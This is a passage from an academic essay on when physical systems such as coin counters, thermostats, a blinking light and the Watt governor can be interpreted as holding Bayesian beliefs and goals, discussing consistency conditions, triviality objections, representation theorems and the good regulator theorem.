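| tails | (3, 2) | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The two readings attribute different beliefs to the machine about the next toss as well as about the coin. In state (3, 2), the probability of heads on the next toss is 62.5 per cent under the two-coin reading and 60 per cent under the Beta reading, and nothing in the machine determines which reading is right.

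The Beta reading, however, does not work for the first machine. States (1, 1) and (2, 2) both have a difference of zero, so they correspond to a single state of that machine, but the curve for (1, 1) is flat while the curve for (2, 2) peaks at a half.

The Beta distribution is a conjugate prior, which means it belongs to a family of distributions where applying Bayes' rule to one member gives another, so a program only has to update a few parameters. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a changing quantity through noisy measurements, works in a similar way. Virgo (2023) explains in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* that the filter's state consists of the parameters of a bell curve, which each measurement replaces with new ones. A statistician normally starts from a likelihood and looks for a convenient family and an update rule. Baltieri and colleagues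 point out that in the theory of interpretations, we start instead from the update rule, which is the physical machine, and ask whether any family and likelihood fit it.

A prior and a model fit a deterministic machine exactly when any two input sequences that end in the same state lead to the same posterior. This test assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state and that the model gives every input sequence a nonzero probability. The tally stone passes automatically. The machine with two counts passes for any prior over biases, because the order of the flips doesn't affect what they reveal about a fixed coin. It fails for the model in which a stranger may secretly swap the coins, because heads-tails and tails-heads both end in (2, 2) but Bayes' rule requires different posteriors for them, 0.45 and 0.55.

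### Three states and an impossible input

The third machine has states y0, y1 and y2. Suppose its hypotheses are that a coin has two heads and that it has two tails. State y0 stands for even odds, y1 for certainty that the coin has two heads, and y2 for certainty that it has two tails. From y0, a head takes the machine to y1 and a tail takes it to y2. The machine stays in y1 when it receives a head and in y2 when it receives a tail.

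In state y1, the machine is read as certain that the coin is two-headed, which rules out a tail. Virgo and colleagues call such an input "subjectively impossible", though it may well occur if the real coin is an ordinary one. If it does, the left-hand side of the condition is zero for both hypotheses, because the two-headed coin never lands tails and the belief gives the two-tailed coin zero probability. The predicted probability of a tail is also zero, so the condition becomes 0 = 0 whichever state comes next, and any new belief is allowed. In the published example, the machine moves at random after such an input.

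This permissiveness comes from Bayes' rule itself, which divides by the probability of the evidence and so gives no answer when that probability is zero. An objector can use this gap. A light switch, for example, changes position when someone presses it and otherwise stays put. An interpreter can attribute to it a model on which nobody ever presses it, and let "on" stand for a probability of 0.9 that there is life on Mars and "off" for 0.2. While nobody presses the switch, the belief stays the same, as it should when nothing informative happens. The model gives a press zero probability, so Bayes' rule permits any belief after one. The interpretation is consistent, and it isn't trivial in the defined sense, because the two states carry different beliefs. Almost any object that stays as it is until something disturbs it can be interpreted this way.

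Virgo and colleagues list several ways to tighten the definition. One could leave the belief undefined after an impossible input, add a rule for what it should be, or accept only models on which no input is impossible. Under the last option, the switch's two positions must stand for the same belief about Mars, because two presses bring it back to where it was and so a press cannot favour either hypothesis. This option also rules out the three-state machine's interpretation.

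### Machines that move at random

When a machine moves partly by chance, the full condition has an extra factor on each side, the probability T of going from y to y′ on input s:

P(h | y) × P(s | h) × T = P(s | y) × T × P(h | y′)

If T is zero, both sides are zero and the equation imposes no constraint. If T is positive, it cancels from both sides. This proves the first of two general results, that the possible interpretations depend only on which transitions can happen, not on how likely they are. A transition that occurs once in a million inputs constrains the interpretation as much as one that occurs half the time.

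The second result concerns finite machines in which every transition has positive probability, so that any input in any state may lead to any state. Pick a state y. The predicted probabilities of the inputs add up to one, so at least one input s has a positive predicted probability. After s the machine may be in any state y′, and for each of them the condition gives:

P(h | y′) = P(h | y) × P(s | h) / P(s | y)

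The right-hand side does not contain y′, so every state must stand for the same belief, and the interpretation is trivial. The proof also works for filtering, where the hidden variable may change, if we replace the product P(h | y) × P(s | h) with the joint probability of the input and the new value of the hidden variable.

### What this costs the objection

The second result shows that no choice of prior or likelihood gives machines of that random kind a non-trivial reading. For those machines, it therefore refutes the strong form of the objection's third premise, that such a reading exists.

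Finite machines are in a similar position even without randomness, as long as the hidden variable is fixed and the model treats every input as possible under every hypothesis. If such a machine receives the same input repeatedly, it eventually returns to an earlier state, and so to the odds it had then between any two hypotheses. Each input multiplied those odds by the same factor, so the factor must be 1. The same argument applies to every input, so no input ever changes the attributed belief. Evidence about a fixed coin can accumulate without limit, but a finite set of states can represent only finitely many degrees of confidence. The two counting machines avoid the problem because they have infinitely many states, and the three-state machine avoids it because its model treats some inputs as impossible under some hypotheses. A real counter has a highest number it can show and no impossible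 inputs, so it cannot avoid the problem in either way.

Much of the freedom comes back if the hidden variable can change. Suppose someone draws a new coin at random before each flip, and a two-state device records only the latest result. Reading its states as probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the coin just flipped is exactly right.

One reading also fits every machine without randomness. Suppose an exact copy of the machine exists outside it and receives the same inputs. Let the copy's state be the hidden variable, and let each state of the machine stand for certainty that the copy is in that same state. After any input both move to the same new state, so the belief is always what Bayes' rule requires. If a rock's exact physical states follow one another without chance, the rock has this reading too, and the objector is right in this case. The reading only restates the machine's transition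 table in the language of belief. Baltieri and colleagues find the same result in their work on regulators, where a one-to-one model leaves the belief "(trivially) concentrated on a single hidden state". One can exclude such readings by adding a requirement, absent from the consistency condition, that the belief is sometimes uncertain and that inputs sometimes reduce the uncertainty.

Economists have studied how much a free choice of likelihood can explain when they know a person's beliefs but not how the person interprets the evidence. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, prove what they call an "anything goes" result. They show that a set of reactions is Bayesian under some likelihood exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with every weight positive. Suppose a belief starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 after a head and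 falls to 0.4 after a tail. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 average the posteriors to 0.5, and the likelihood of heads is 0.36 if the belief is true and 0.04 if it is false. Any rise after one result and fall after the other would also work. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that, from finite records of people's choices, "Bayesian updating itself is not testable".

A machine gives the interpreter less room than a single update does, because the likelihoods that explain the first update must also explain all the others. With likelihoods of 0.36 and 0.04, a head in the state that stands for 0.9 must lead to a state that stands for about 0.988, and a tail must lead to one that stands for about 0.857. The updates from the first state fix the likelihoods, so the interpreter has nothing left to adjust from the second state on. An observer can check this from the whole transition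 rule but not from a single update.

One statistical test doesn't require the likelihood. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals (2021)* explains that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, exactly as much as uncertainty falls. Movement is the squared change in the probability b, and uncertainty is b(1 − b). When the counter's belief goes from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, movement is 0.0625, and uncertainty also falls by 0.0625, from 0.25 to 0.1875. But the average must be taken over what actually happens, so the test also assumes that the model is correct. The counter that receives strictly alternating heads and tails fails the test, although every update is consistent, because its belief keeps moving with no lasting fall in uncertainty.

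### Why slight noise destroys exact interpretations

Now suppose the counter sticks once in a thousand flips. A head in state 0 may then lead to state 1 or leave the counter in state 0. Both outcomes are possible, so both states must carry the posterior and therefore stand for the same belief. The same argument applies to states 1 and 2, and to each later pair of neighbouring states. On any model that allows both heads and tails in every state, a counter that is right 99.9 per cent of the time therefore has only trivial interpretations. Yet most of its transitions are still impossible, since it never jumps from 0 to 5, for example. Some impossible transitions are necessary for a non-trivial reading, but they are not sufficient.

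This result is awkward for anyone who hoped the condition would separate real reasoners from rocks. Stray radiation can flip memory cells in a laptop running a program for Bayes' rule. If the laptop has even a minute chance of going from any state to any other in one step, it has no non-trivial exact interpretation. Brains are far noisier than laptops. Applied literally, the condition defeats the triviality objection by ruling out Bayesian beliefs in nearly everything, including the systems people invented the description for. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism.

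An interpreter can sometimes rescue the reading by redrawing the boundary of the machine and counting the sticking as a third input, "nothing registered", with the same probability under both hypotheses. This input carries no information, so the belief should stay the same, as it does when the counter sticks. The counter is now deterministic, and its old interpretation applies again. But the same move also permits false models. If vibration sometimes pushes the counter forward by one, the interpreter can call the vibration an input that is three times as likely under the first hypothesis. That is false of the vibration, but the definition allows it because the attributed model need not match the world.

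### Approximate updating

The more natural remedy is to accept updates that approximately follow Bayes' rule. Virgo and colleagues expect approximate inference to have its own consistency condition but leave it to future work. The free energy principle already uses approximate inference. Whether the triviality objection applies again under a looser condition depends on how one measures the error.

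A fixed tolerance for each step does let triviality back in. If we allow an error of 0.01, we can attribute to any machine a model on which the inputs carry no information, and assign its states any probabilities between 0.5 and 0.51. The belief should not change, and it never changes by more than 0.01, so every such assignment passes. Small errors can also add up. If the belief is about which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time and one that does so 49 per cent of the time, a belief stuck at 0.5 is off by only 0.01 after one head. After a hundred heads in a row it is off by 0.48, because Bayes' rule gives 0.98 for the first coin.

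It makes more sense to compare the error with how much learning the interpretation claims. When the sticky counter misses a head in state 0, its belief is 0.25 too low, but it misses only one flip in a thousand, so the average error in that state is 0.00025, compared with a normal change of 0.25. In the arbitrary assignment, all of the movement is error. Unlike the exact condition, the average error takes transition probabilities into account. It should, because a counter that sticks once in a thousand flips is better than one that sticks half the time. Using an average also means the interpreter must decide how much error is too much.

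In their work on regulators, Virgo and colleagues loosen the rule in only one direction. They treat a belief as a set of possibilities without probabilities, and the new set may be larger than the one strict reasoning gives but never smaller. If the clues leave drawers A and B as the places where a key might be, the attributed belief may be "A, B or C" but not "A". A device may therefore miss a clue and stay undecided, which allows for some noise, but it may not rule out a possibility that the clues leave open. If every transition is possible, however, this rule also permits only trivial readings of a fixed hidden variable. Each possibility in one state's set is compatible with some input, and after that input the machine may be in any state, so every state's set has to contain that possibility.

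Some departures from Bayes' rule are too regular to count as noise, but an interpreter can often explain them by changing the likelihood. Suppose a device displays its probability that a coin favours heads, and seeing one head raises it from 50 to 62.5 per cent. That rise is too small if the two possible coins have a 3/4 and a 1/4 chance of landing heads, but exactly right if the chances are 5/8 and 3/8. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang 2026) describes people who react this way because they only half trust what they hear. They apply Bayes' rule exactly, but to a mixture of the stated likelihood and some suspected alternative. If they half trust the stated chances of 3/4 and 1/4, and the alternative is a fair coin under either hypothesis, the mixture gives 5/8 and 3/8.

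Noor and Yang are uneasy about earlier work that asks only whether some likelihood would make a person's reactions Bayesian, because that constrains the analyst so little. They also ask for a plausible reason for the person to hold that likelihood, and for consequences that further data could contradict. Distrust has such a consequence. If a message becomes rarer by the same proportion under every hypothesis, Bayes' rule with full trust gives the same posterior as before, but a distrustful person may react differently, like someone who gets an email from a work acquaintance asking for money and begins to wonder who sent it.

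## A doorstop and a fixed routine: choosing beliefs and goals together

The counters and the tally stone only take in flips. If a system also acts, its actions have to make sense given the beliefs attributed to it. This limits the interpreter less than it seems to, because an action makes sense only relative to a goal, and the interpreter chooses the goal too.

### Acting on a belief

Biehl and Virgo's test for systems that act has two parts. The system's states must satisfy the consistency condition, with a model in which actions may influence the hidden variable. In every state, the system must also take the action with the highest expected long-run reward under the belief assigned to that state, with later rewards counting for less. Engineers call this kind of problem, where one must act without seeing the hidden variable, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The rewards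 are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

Suppose a lamp attached to the counter of heads minus tails glows green when the surplus of heads is two or more, and red otherwise. An interpreter reads green as the guess that the coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and red as the guess that this probability is 1/4. The reading fails if the two hypotheses start out equally probable and both mistakes are equally bad. At a surplus of one, the 3/4 hypothesis already has a probability of 0.75, so the lamp should be green, but it is still red.

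The interpreter can repair this by changing the goal. If wrongly guessing the 3/4 coin is five times as bad as wrongly guessing the 1/4 coin, green is the better guess only when the odds on the 3/4 coin exceed 5 to 1. The odds are 3 to 1 at a surplus of one and 9 to 1 at a surplus of two, so the lamp changes colour in the right place. Changing the starting belief instead works equally well. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the starting odds on the 3/4 coin are 1 to 5, the odds are 3 to 5 at a surplus of one and 9 to 5 at a surplus of two, so green again becomes the better guess at two. The lamp's behaviour is the same whether the device is read as cautious about a particular mistake or as doubtful about the 3/4 coin from the start.

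Neither repair works for some behaviour. A lamp that glowed green at even surpluses and red at odd ones would be wrong under any prior odds and any penalties for the two mistakes, since each extra head makes the 3/4 coin more likely. But an interpreter who may also replace the model can bring back the imaginary copy of the machine, which receives the same inputs and always matches its state. The interpreter takes the copy's state as the hidden variable and sets the reward to 1 for the colour the lamp actually shows in that state and 0 for the other. Every action the lamp takes is then optimal, and the same method works for any deterministic machine.

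### A light that blinks on and off

McGregor and colleagues reach a more general result by ignoring internal states. They start from behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after every possible history of inputs and outputs. This includes how the system would respond to inputs that never arrive, so counterfactual robustness is built in.

In this framework, a reading is an imagined environment that takes in the system's outputs and returns inputs. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the system never sees. A reading is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely than the system's own to produce at least one success in that environment. The environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants, and need not resemble the real surroundings.

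Every system trivially has a permitted reading. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines a "doom" environment in which no behaviour has any chance of success, so all behaviours are equally optimal. A rock, a person and a random number generator therefore all behave optimally on the assumption that nothing they do can help.

A stricter requirement, that the behaviour be the *only* best one, excludes doom. The environment then specifies the behaviour, because anyone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could work out exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that the behaviours that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, those that involve no chance, so it does not single out real agents.

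A light blinks on and off forever. In an imagined environment, each correct step has a 1/2 probability of bringing success, and a single wrong step ends all chance of it. After n correct steps, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 2^(−n).

| Steps taken | Chance of success if the light keeps to its routine | Chance if it first errs at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
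| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.75 |

Keeping to the routine brings the chance as close to 1 as one likes. Any departure caps it below 1, though only very slightly if the first error comes at step 1,000. The routine is therefore the only best behaviour, and the light counts as pursuing its goal perfectly rationally.

The published proof uses a probability of 3/4 and has an error take effect one step later, but any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work. With a probability of 1, the light would succeed at the first step and could then do anything. If the system responds to inputs, such as a light that skips a blink after a loud noise, the imagined environment must also produce every input with nonzero probability at every step. Otherwise, the system's response to an input that could not occur would not affect its success, and several behaviours would be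 equally successful.

A random behaviour can never be the only optimal one. Suppose the light flips a fair coin at step 3 to decide whether to follow its routine, and follows it at every other step. Its chance of success approaches 1 half the time and stays at 0.75 the other half, which averages 0.875. A random behaviour's chance of success is always an average over the behaviours it mixes, and at least one of those does at least as well as the average. A light that randomly fails once in a million blinks therefore has no environment that specifies it, just as the counter that occasionally sticks had no exact non-trivial interpretation. The light can still tie for best in an environment where two actions are equally good, but that interpretation does not predict which one the light will take.

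### A no-go theorem for behavioural tests

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". An observer might try to identify agents by looking for some special way they behave, and Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a Bayesian test of this kind in 2018. The theorem shows that asking whether there is a goal for which the behaviour is uniquely best is the wrong test, because it separates deterministic systems from random ones and so groups clockwork with an ideal chess player.

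This does not rule out every behavioural test. An observer could decide beforehand which goals and surroundings are plausible, for instance by favouring those with a short description, and then ask whether they explain the behaviour better than a mechanical account does. But the result would depend on that decision, which a critic can dispute.

McGregor and colleagues do not recommend the readings that their proof supplies. Their reading of the blinking light in effect gives it the belief that it must do exactly what it does or fail. They suspect that such a belief will rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. Writing down the environment means listing the correct step for every situation, and that list is the behaviour to be explained. Dennett made the same complaint about reading a lectern as wanting to stay where it is.

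Their framework also identifies a belief entirely by the behaviour it would make optimal, so it cannot distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A person might act on the first at once but need a moment to work out the second, and McGregor and colleagues think that explaining such delays and errors would require much more machinery.

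### Bayesian updating without a constraint on states

In this framework, Bayesian updating follows automatically from optimal behaviour. If a behaviour is best for some imagined environment, then after any possible run of inputs and outputs, the rest of the behaviour is best for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule under the assumption that success has not yet occurred, although the system has no evidence about this. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

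They illustrate the reason with a system that has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters place X, and if it fails, it enters place Y. Its sensors cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Only one success counts, so the system should choose B even though it is probably in X. Value-laden filtering attributes to it the certainty that it is in Y, while ordinary Bayesian updating would give Y a probability of only 0.1.

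The interpreter can restore ordinary updating by changing the goal. In a modified environment, success never occurs a second time, so there is nothing more to gain from X. A system that gives X a probability of 0.9 will then still choose B. Every possible behaviour has the same chance of success in both environments, so an observer could not tell from behaviour whether a system is certain of Y or thinks Y unlikely.

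Updating is so easy here because the interpreter assigns beliefs to histories, not states. Under the consistency condition, each state stands for only one belief. In the behavioural framework, two histories that leave a system in the same state can receive different beliefs, as long as the system's future behaviour is best for both. The interpreter can therefore assign beliefs by history again, as with the tally stone.

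Limits on memory reduce this freedom. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* adapts a classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to turn off a motorway at the second of an endless series of identical exits but cannot remember having passed any. If the driver turns at each exit with probability p, the chance of success is (1 − p) × p, which peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2. No other behaviour does as well for a driver without memory. But once the driver has passed one exit, the updated problem calls for turning at the next, and the driver still turns only half the time. The driver can therefore be read as having the belief and goal in the original problem, but not as updating that belief correctly. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this may eventually help to separate good readings from poor ones.

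### A thermostat and its regulating set

Another way to restrict an interpreter is to start with a task that a system performs in a particular environment. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo and colleagues point out that the paper's theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. The "good regulator theorem" that Virgo and colleagues published in 2025 uses a weaker condition than being a model, under which a regulator has a model if an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment that update consistently.

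A simple thermostat shows how the theorem works. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. After each change, a sensor reports "cold" at 20 °C or below, "warm" at 23 °C or above, and "fine" in between. The heater switches on at "cold", switches off at "warm" and otherwise stays as it is. The observer counts temperatures from 19 to 25 °C as good.

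If the heater is on at 20 °C, the room warms through 21 and 22 to 23, where the heater switches off. The room then cools back to 20, where the heater switches on again. The thermostat and the room together pass through six combinations: heater on at 20, 21 or 22 °C, and heater off at 23, 22 or 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues call such a collection a regulating set. It must contain at least one combination, every combination in it must be good, and the system must never leave it. A regulator is good if a regulating set exists for it.

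The observer can now read beliefs off the regulating set. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22 °C, because those are the temperatures that accompany "on" in the set. When the heater is off, it "believes" 21, 22 or 23 °C. If B is the present set of possibilities, a the action and s the sensor's report, strict reasoning leads to this new set:

update(B, a, s) = all states y′ such that, for some y in B, action a turns y into y′ and produces report s

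When the heater is on, its state stands for the belief that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22. Heating changes these possibilities to 21, 22 and 23. A report of "fine" leaves 21 and 22, and the heater stays on. "On" covers both temperatures but also includes 20, which counts as forgetting and is allowed by the definition. A report of "warm" leaves only 23, and the heater turns off. "Off" stands for a set that includes 23.

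According to the theorem, a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs about that environment that update consistently and that always imply the goal is being met. At least one of the system's states must also carry a belief that some state of the environment satisfies. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Assign to each state x of the regulator the set of environment states y that accompany x in the regulating set.
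2. Suppose that the regulator is in x and that y is one of the environment states it believes possible. Then x and y together belong to the regulating set.
3. The system never leaves that set, so the next states, x′ and y′, belong to it too. This means that y′ is among the possibilities assigned to x′.
4. Since this holds for every y in the old belief, the new belief includes everything that strict reasoning leaves open, which is what consistency requires.
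5. Every combination in the regulating set is good, so whatever the regulator believes possible is compatible with its goal.

Conversely, given consistent beliefs of this kind, pairing each state with every possibility its beliefs allow gives a regulating set.

### The doorstop and the detective

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has one state, no sensors and no moving parts, and holds the door open just by being there. The observer must assign the whole regulating set to that single state. This is roughly the belief that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. The belief is the same after every step, so the interpretation is trivial even if the belief and the environment are complicated.

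Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. The detective's state has to depend on what the evidence has ruled out, because the next useful question depends on it. The beliefs that the theorem supplies therefore narrow as the case proceeds. Virgo and colleagues call the detective highly "intertwined" with the environment. Most interesting systems lie between the doorstop and the detective, but Virgo and colleagues offer no way to measure where a given system falls.

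This answers the examples from artificial life, since an agent that appears to work without a model may have a nearly trivial one. But we then learn little about an agent from the fact that it "has a model". Conant and Ashby had concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice, and a carpenter can make a doorstop without following it.

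### What the observer chooses and what the system settles

The thermostat has other regulating sets besides the six combinations. The largest regulating set inside the good range pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24 °C and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25 °C. An observer who uses this set will attribute vaguer beliefs to the thermostat, even though the device, room and goal are the same.

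Virgo and colleagues say that the patterns that permit an interpretation are real, and rewiring the thermostat shows what they mean. If the thermostat turned the heater on when the room was warm and off when it was cold, the room would eventually leave the range from 19 to 25 °C, whatever its starting temperature. No regulating set would exist within that range, however the observer interpreted the system. Whether a proposed set is closed depends on the thermostat's wiring and how the room heats and cools, so an experiment can settle it.

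The theorem fixes the model by tying it to an environment, but it does not restrict the goal. An observer could say that the rewired thermostat is excellent at keeping a room above 21 °C, provided that it starts at 22 °C with the heater on. If the observer counts every possible state as good, every system is a regulator. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the goal may come from a designer's specification or stand in for a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history. For example, a biologist might define the good states as those in which the organism still exists. An observer who chooses a goal on such grounds can discover that a system fails to meet it.

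### Probabilities derived from preferences

Decision theorists have a much older method of getting beliefs and goals together. They start from a person's preferences among acts or gambles, including many that nobody will ever offer. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if these preferences satisfy certain conditions, exactly one assignment of probabilities, together with a scale of utilities, represents the person as maximising expected utility. Such theorems are called representation theorems.

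They are meant to give a unique reading, which the blinking light lacks, but they also start with more information. McGregor and colleagues assume only behaviour, and we can infer preferences from behaviour only if we already know the beliefs behind it. A person who carries an umbrella may dislike rain and expect it, or may like umbrellas.

Even full knowledge of a person's preferences does not settle their degrees of belief. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, observed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that people maximise expected utility. Zynda's example replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so a certainty gets 10 and an impossibility gets 1. The two possibilities for which coin it is, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, get 7.75 and 3.25. These add up to 11,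 but they should add up to 10 because the coin is certain to be one of the two.

To keep the preferences the same, we change the rule for valuing an act. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by the new degree of belief in that outcome, then subtracts the utility once. For example, suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 5 units of utility and a bet that pays 8 if the coin is the 3/4 coin and nothing otherwise.

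| | Bet paying 8 on the 3/4 coin | Sure gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Zynda's version | 7.75 × 8 − 8 = 54 | 10 × 5 − 5 = 45 |

Every value is multiplied by nine, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Someone who thinks that degrees of belief are real features of a person's mind therefore seems to have to explain why the correct number is 0.75 rather than 7.75.

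In 2008 Alan Hájek gave what he called a flat-footed reply, that the usual axioms define probability and numbers like Zynda's do not satisfy them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a better reply, that only numerical functions can obey or break those axioms. A person's confidence is not itself a number, and two sets of numbers may describe it equally well, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe one temperature. The paper defends a "structural" realism on which p, 10p, 9p + 1 and 10 to the power p are notations for the same beliefs, each with its own rule for combining them with utilities. Under the last of these, the two coins have values of about 5.62 and 1.78, which *multiply* to 10, the value of a certainty. On this view, Zynda's example threatens only the idea that one particular number is in the head.

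The same paper describes a rival representation that is much harder to dismiss as notation. It gives the 3/4 coin a probability of 0.25 and the 1/4 coin a probability of 0.75, the reverse of before. It also makes any prize worth three times as much if the coin is the 3/4 coin and a third as much if it is the other. The bet is then worth 0.25 × 24 = 6 and the sure gain is worth 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5/3 = 5, as in the ordinary case. The preferences are the same, but the two representations differ on which coin is more likely.

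Some philosophers treat only comparisons of confidence as real. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, argues that being more confident of one thing than of another is psychologically real, while numerical degrees are not. This suits Zynda's rescaling, which never changes which of two things is more likely. It is less clear how to interpret the claim that someone is *twice* as confident of one thing as of another, because the rescaling turns 0.5 and 0.25 into 5.5 and 3.25, and 5.5 is not twice 3.25. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, maintains that at least some versions of the view can make sense of such claims. Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, objects that the view cannot handle comparisons between people. Ann and Bob might rank every possibility in the same order while Ann is more confident of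 rain than Bob is. Relying only on comparisons also doesn't help with the reversed coins, where the comparison itself changes.

The non-uniqueness weakens one argument for realism about degrees of belief, the argument that suitable preferences show which degrees of belief a person has, but it does not refute realism itself. Meacham and Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief are or justify the rule that they should obey the probability laws. A realist can accept this and look for other evidence, such as how the person's internal states respond to new information. A constructivist, who regards probabilities only as a way of summarising preferences, has nothing more to look for, because on that view the reversed coins and the ordinary ones describe the same person.

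### Wald's complete class theorem

People sometimes cite Abraham Wald's 1947 result as proof that every sensible decision-maker is implicitly Bayesian. One decision rule dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. Complete class theorems, of which Wald's is the best known, show that under various technical assumptions any undominated rule minimises expected loss for some prior.

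Suppose someone must guess after a single flip which of the two coins was flipped, and all wrong guesses are equally bad. The table shows the chance of a wrong guess under four rules.

| Rule | If it is the 3/4 coin | If it is the 1/4 coin | Priors on the 3/4 coin that make the rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the 3/4 coin after heads, the other after tails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Always guess the 3/4 coin | 0 | 1 | 0.75 or more |
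| Always guess the 1/4 coin | 1 | 0 | 0.25 or less |
| Guess the 1/4 coin after heads, the other after tails | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |

The last rule is dominated, and no prior makes it best. Each of the others is best for a range of priors, so if we know that a person follows the first rule, we can infer only that a prior between 0.25 and 0.75 *would* justify it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a prior is accurate, and it gives no reason to think that the person holds it, calculates with it or would update it by Bayes' rule. A lookup table with two entries can follow the first rule perfectly without calculating with a prior.

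It can exclude the last rule only because the statistician has already fixed the possible coins, the likelihoods and the penalty for each mistake. An interpreter who is free to choose the loss function can penalize correct guesses instead of wrong ones, and the worst rule in the table then minimizes the expected loss.

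## The steam engine governor: a model written by the observer

An interpreter who attributes both beliefs and goals to a system has to make them fit together. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, combines the two by treating a goal as a belief about what the system will observe. On this theory, people who want to be warm expect to feel warm, and they act to make the expectation come true. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) applied the theory to the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The choice was pointed because the governor had been a standard example of control without representation for 25 years.

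### How the governor works

A steam engine in a textile mill speeds up when it gets more steam and slows down when it has more looms to drive. Attaching one more loom could therefore disrupt the looms already running (Weinberger 2025, *Homeostasis and Causal Control*).

In James Watt's solution, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards. As the arms rise, a linkage partly closes the steam valve and the engine slows. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

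### Van Gelder's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that cognition need not be computation. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) compares the governor's role in his argument to the Turing machine's role for people who think the mind is a computer. Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that works by computation, which Bechtel describes in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The imaginary governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. In Watt's governor, the arms, valve and engine all change together rather than in a sequence of steps.

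Van Gelder gave four reasons to deny that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. First, standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Second, a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Third, the two are not even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. His fourth and deepest reason was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation.

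Bechtel argues that the arms do represent the flywheel's speed. For him, a representation carries information about one thing for use by another. The valve cannot respond to the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the linkage could use. If the arms lag behind the speed, that means only that they sometimes misrepresent it, and a representation can influence the thing it represents.

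Bechtel's reply is convincing, but it does not make the governor Bayesian. On his account, the arm angle represents a speed, with no prior or degree of confidence, so anyone who wants to describe the governor in terms of probabilities has to add them.

### The physics

Let ψ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω the speed of the engine. One prime marks a rate of change and two primes an acceleration. The arms and the engine then obey these equations:

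ψ″ = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) ψ′

I ω′ = k cos ψ − G

In the first equation, rotation throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction slows them. The constants are the gear ratio n, gravity g, the arms' length l, the friction b and the mass m of a ball. In the second, k cos ψ is the steam's turning force, which falls as the arms rise. G is the load, and I is the flywheel's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed.

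Everything balances at an angle ψ0 and a speed ω0 that satisfy:

cos ψ0 = G/k and (nω0)² = g / (l cos ψ0)

If the load is half of k, the arms settle at 60 degrees. If extra looms increase the load by a fifth, the arms settle at about 53 degrees and the engine runs about 9 per cent slower. The governor therefore does not hold the speed constant, although textbooks often say it does. Weinberger argues that the governor is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the demand for work.

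Close to the balance point, one can replace the curves in these equations with straight lines. With Δ for a small departure from balance, this gives:

Δψ″ = −(g sin² ψ0 / (l cos ψ0)) Δψ − (b/m) Δψ′ + (2g sin ψ0 / (l ω0)) Δω

Δω′ = −(k/I) sin ψ0 Δψ

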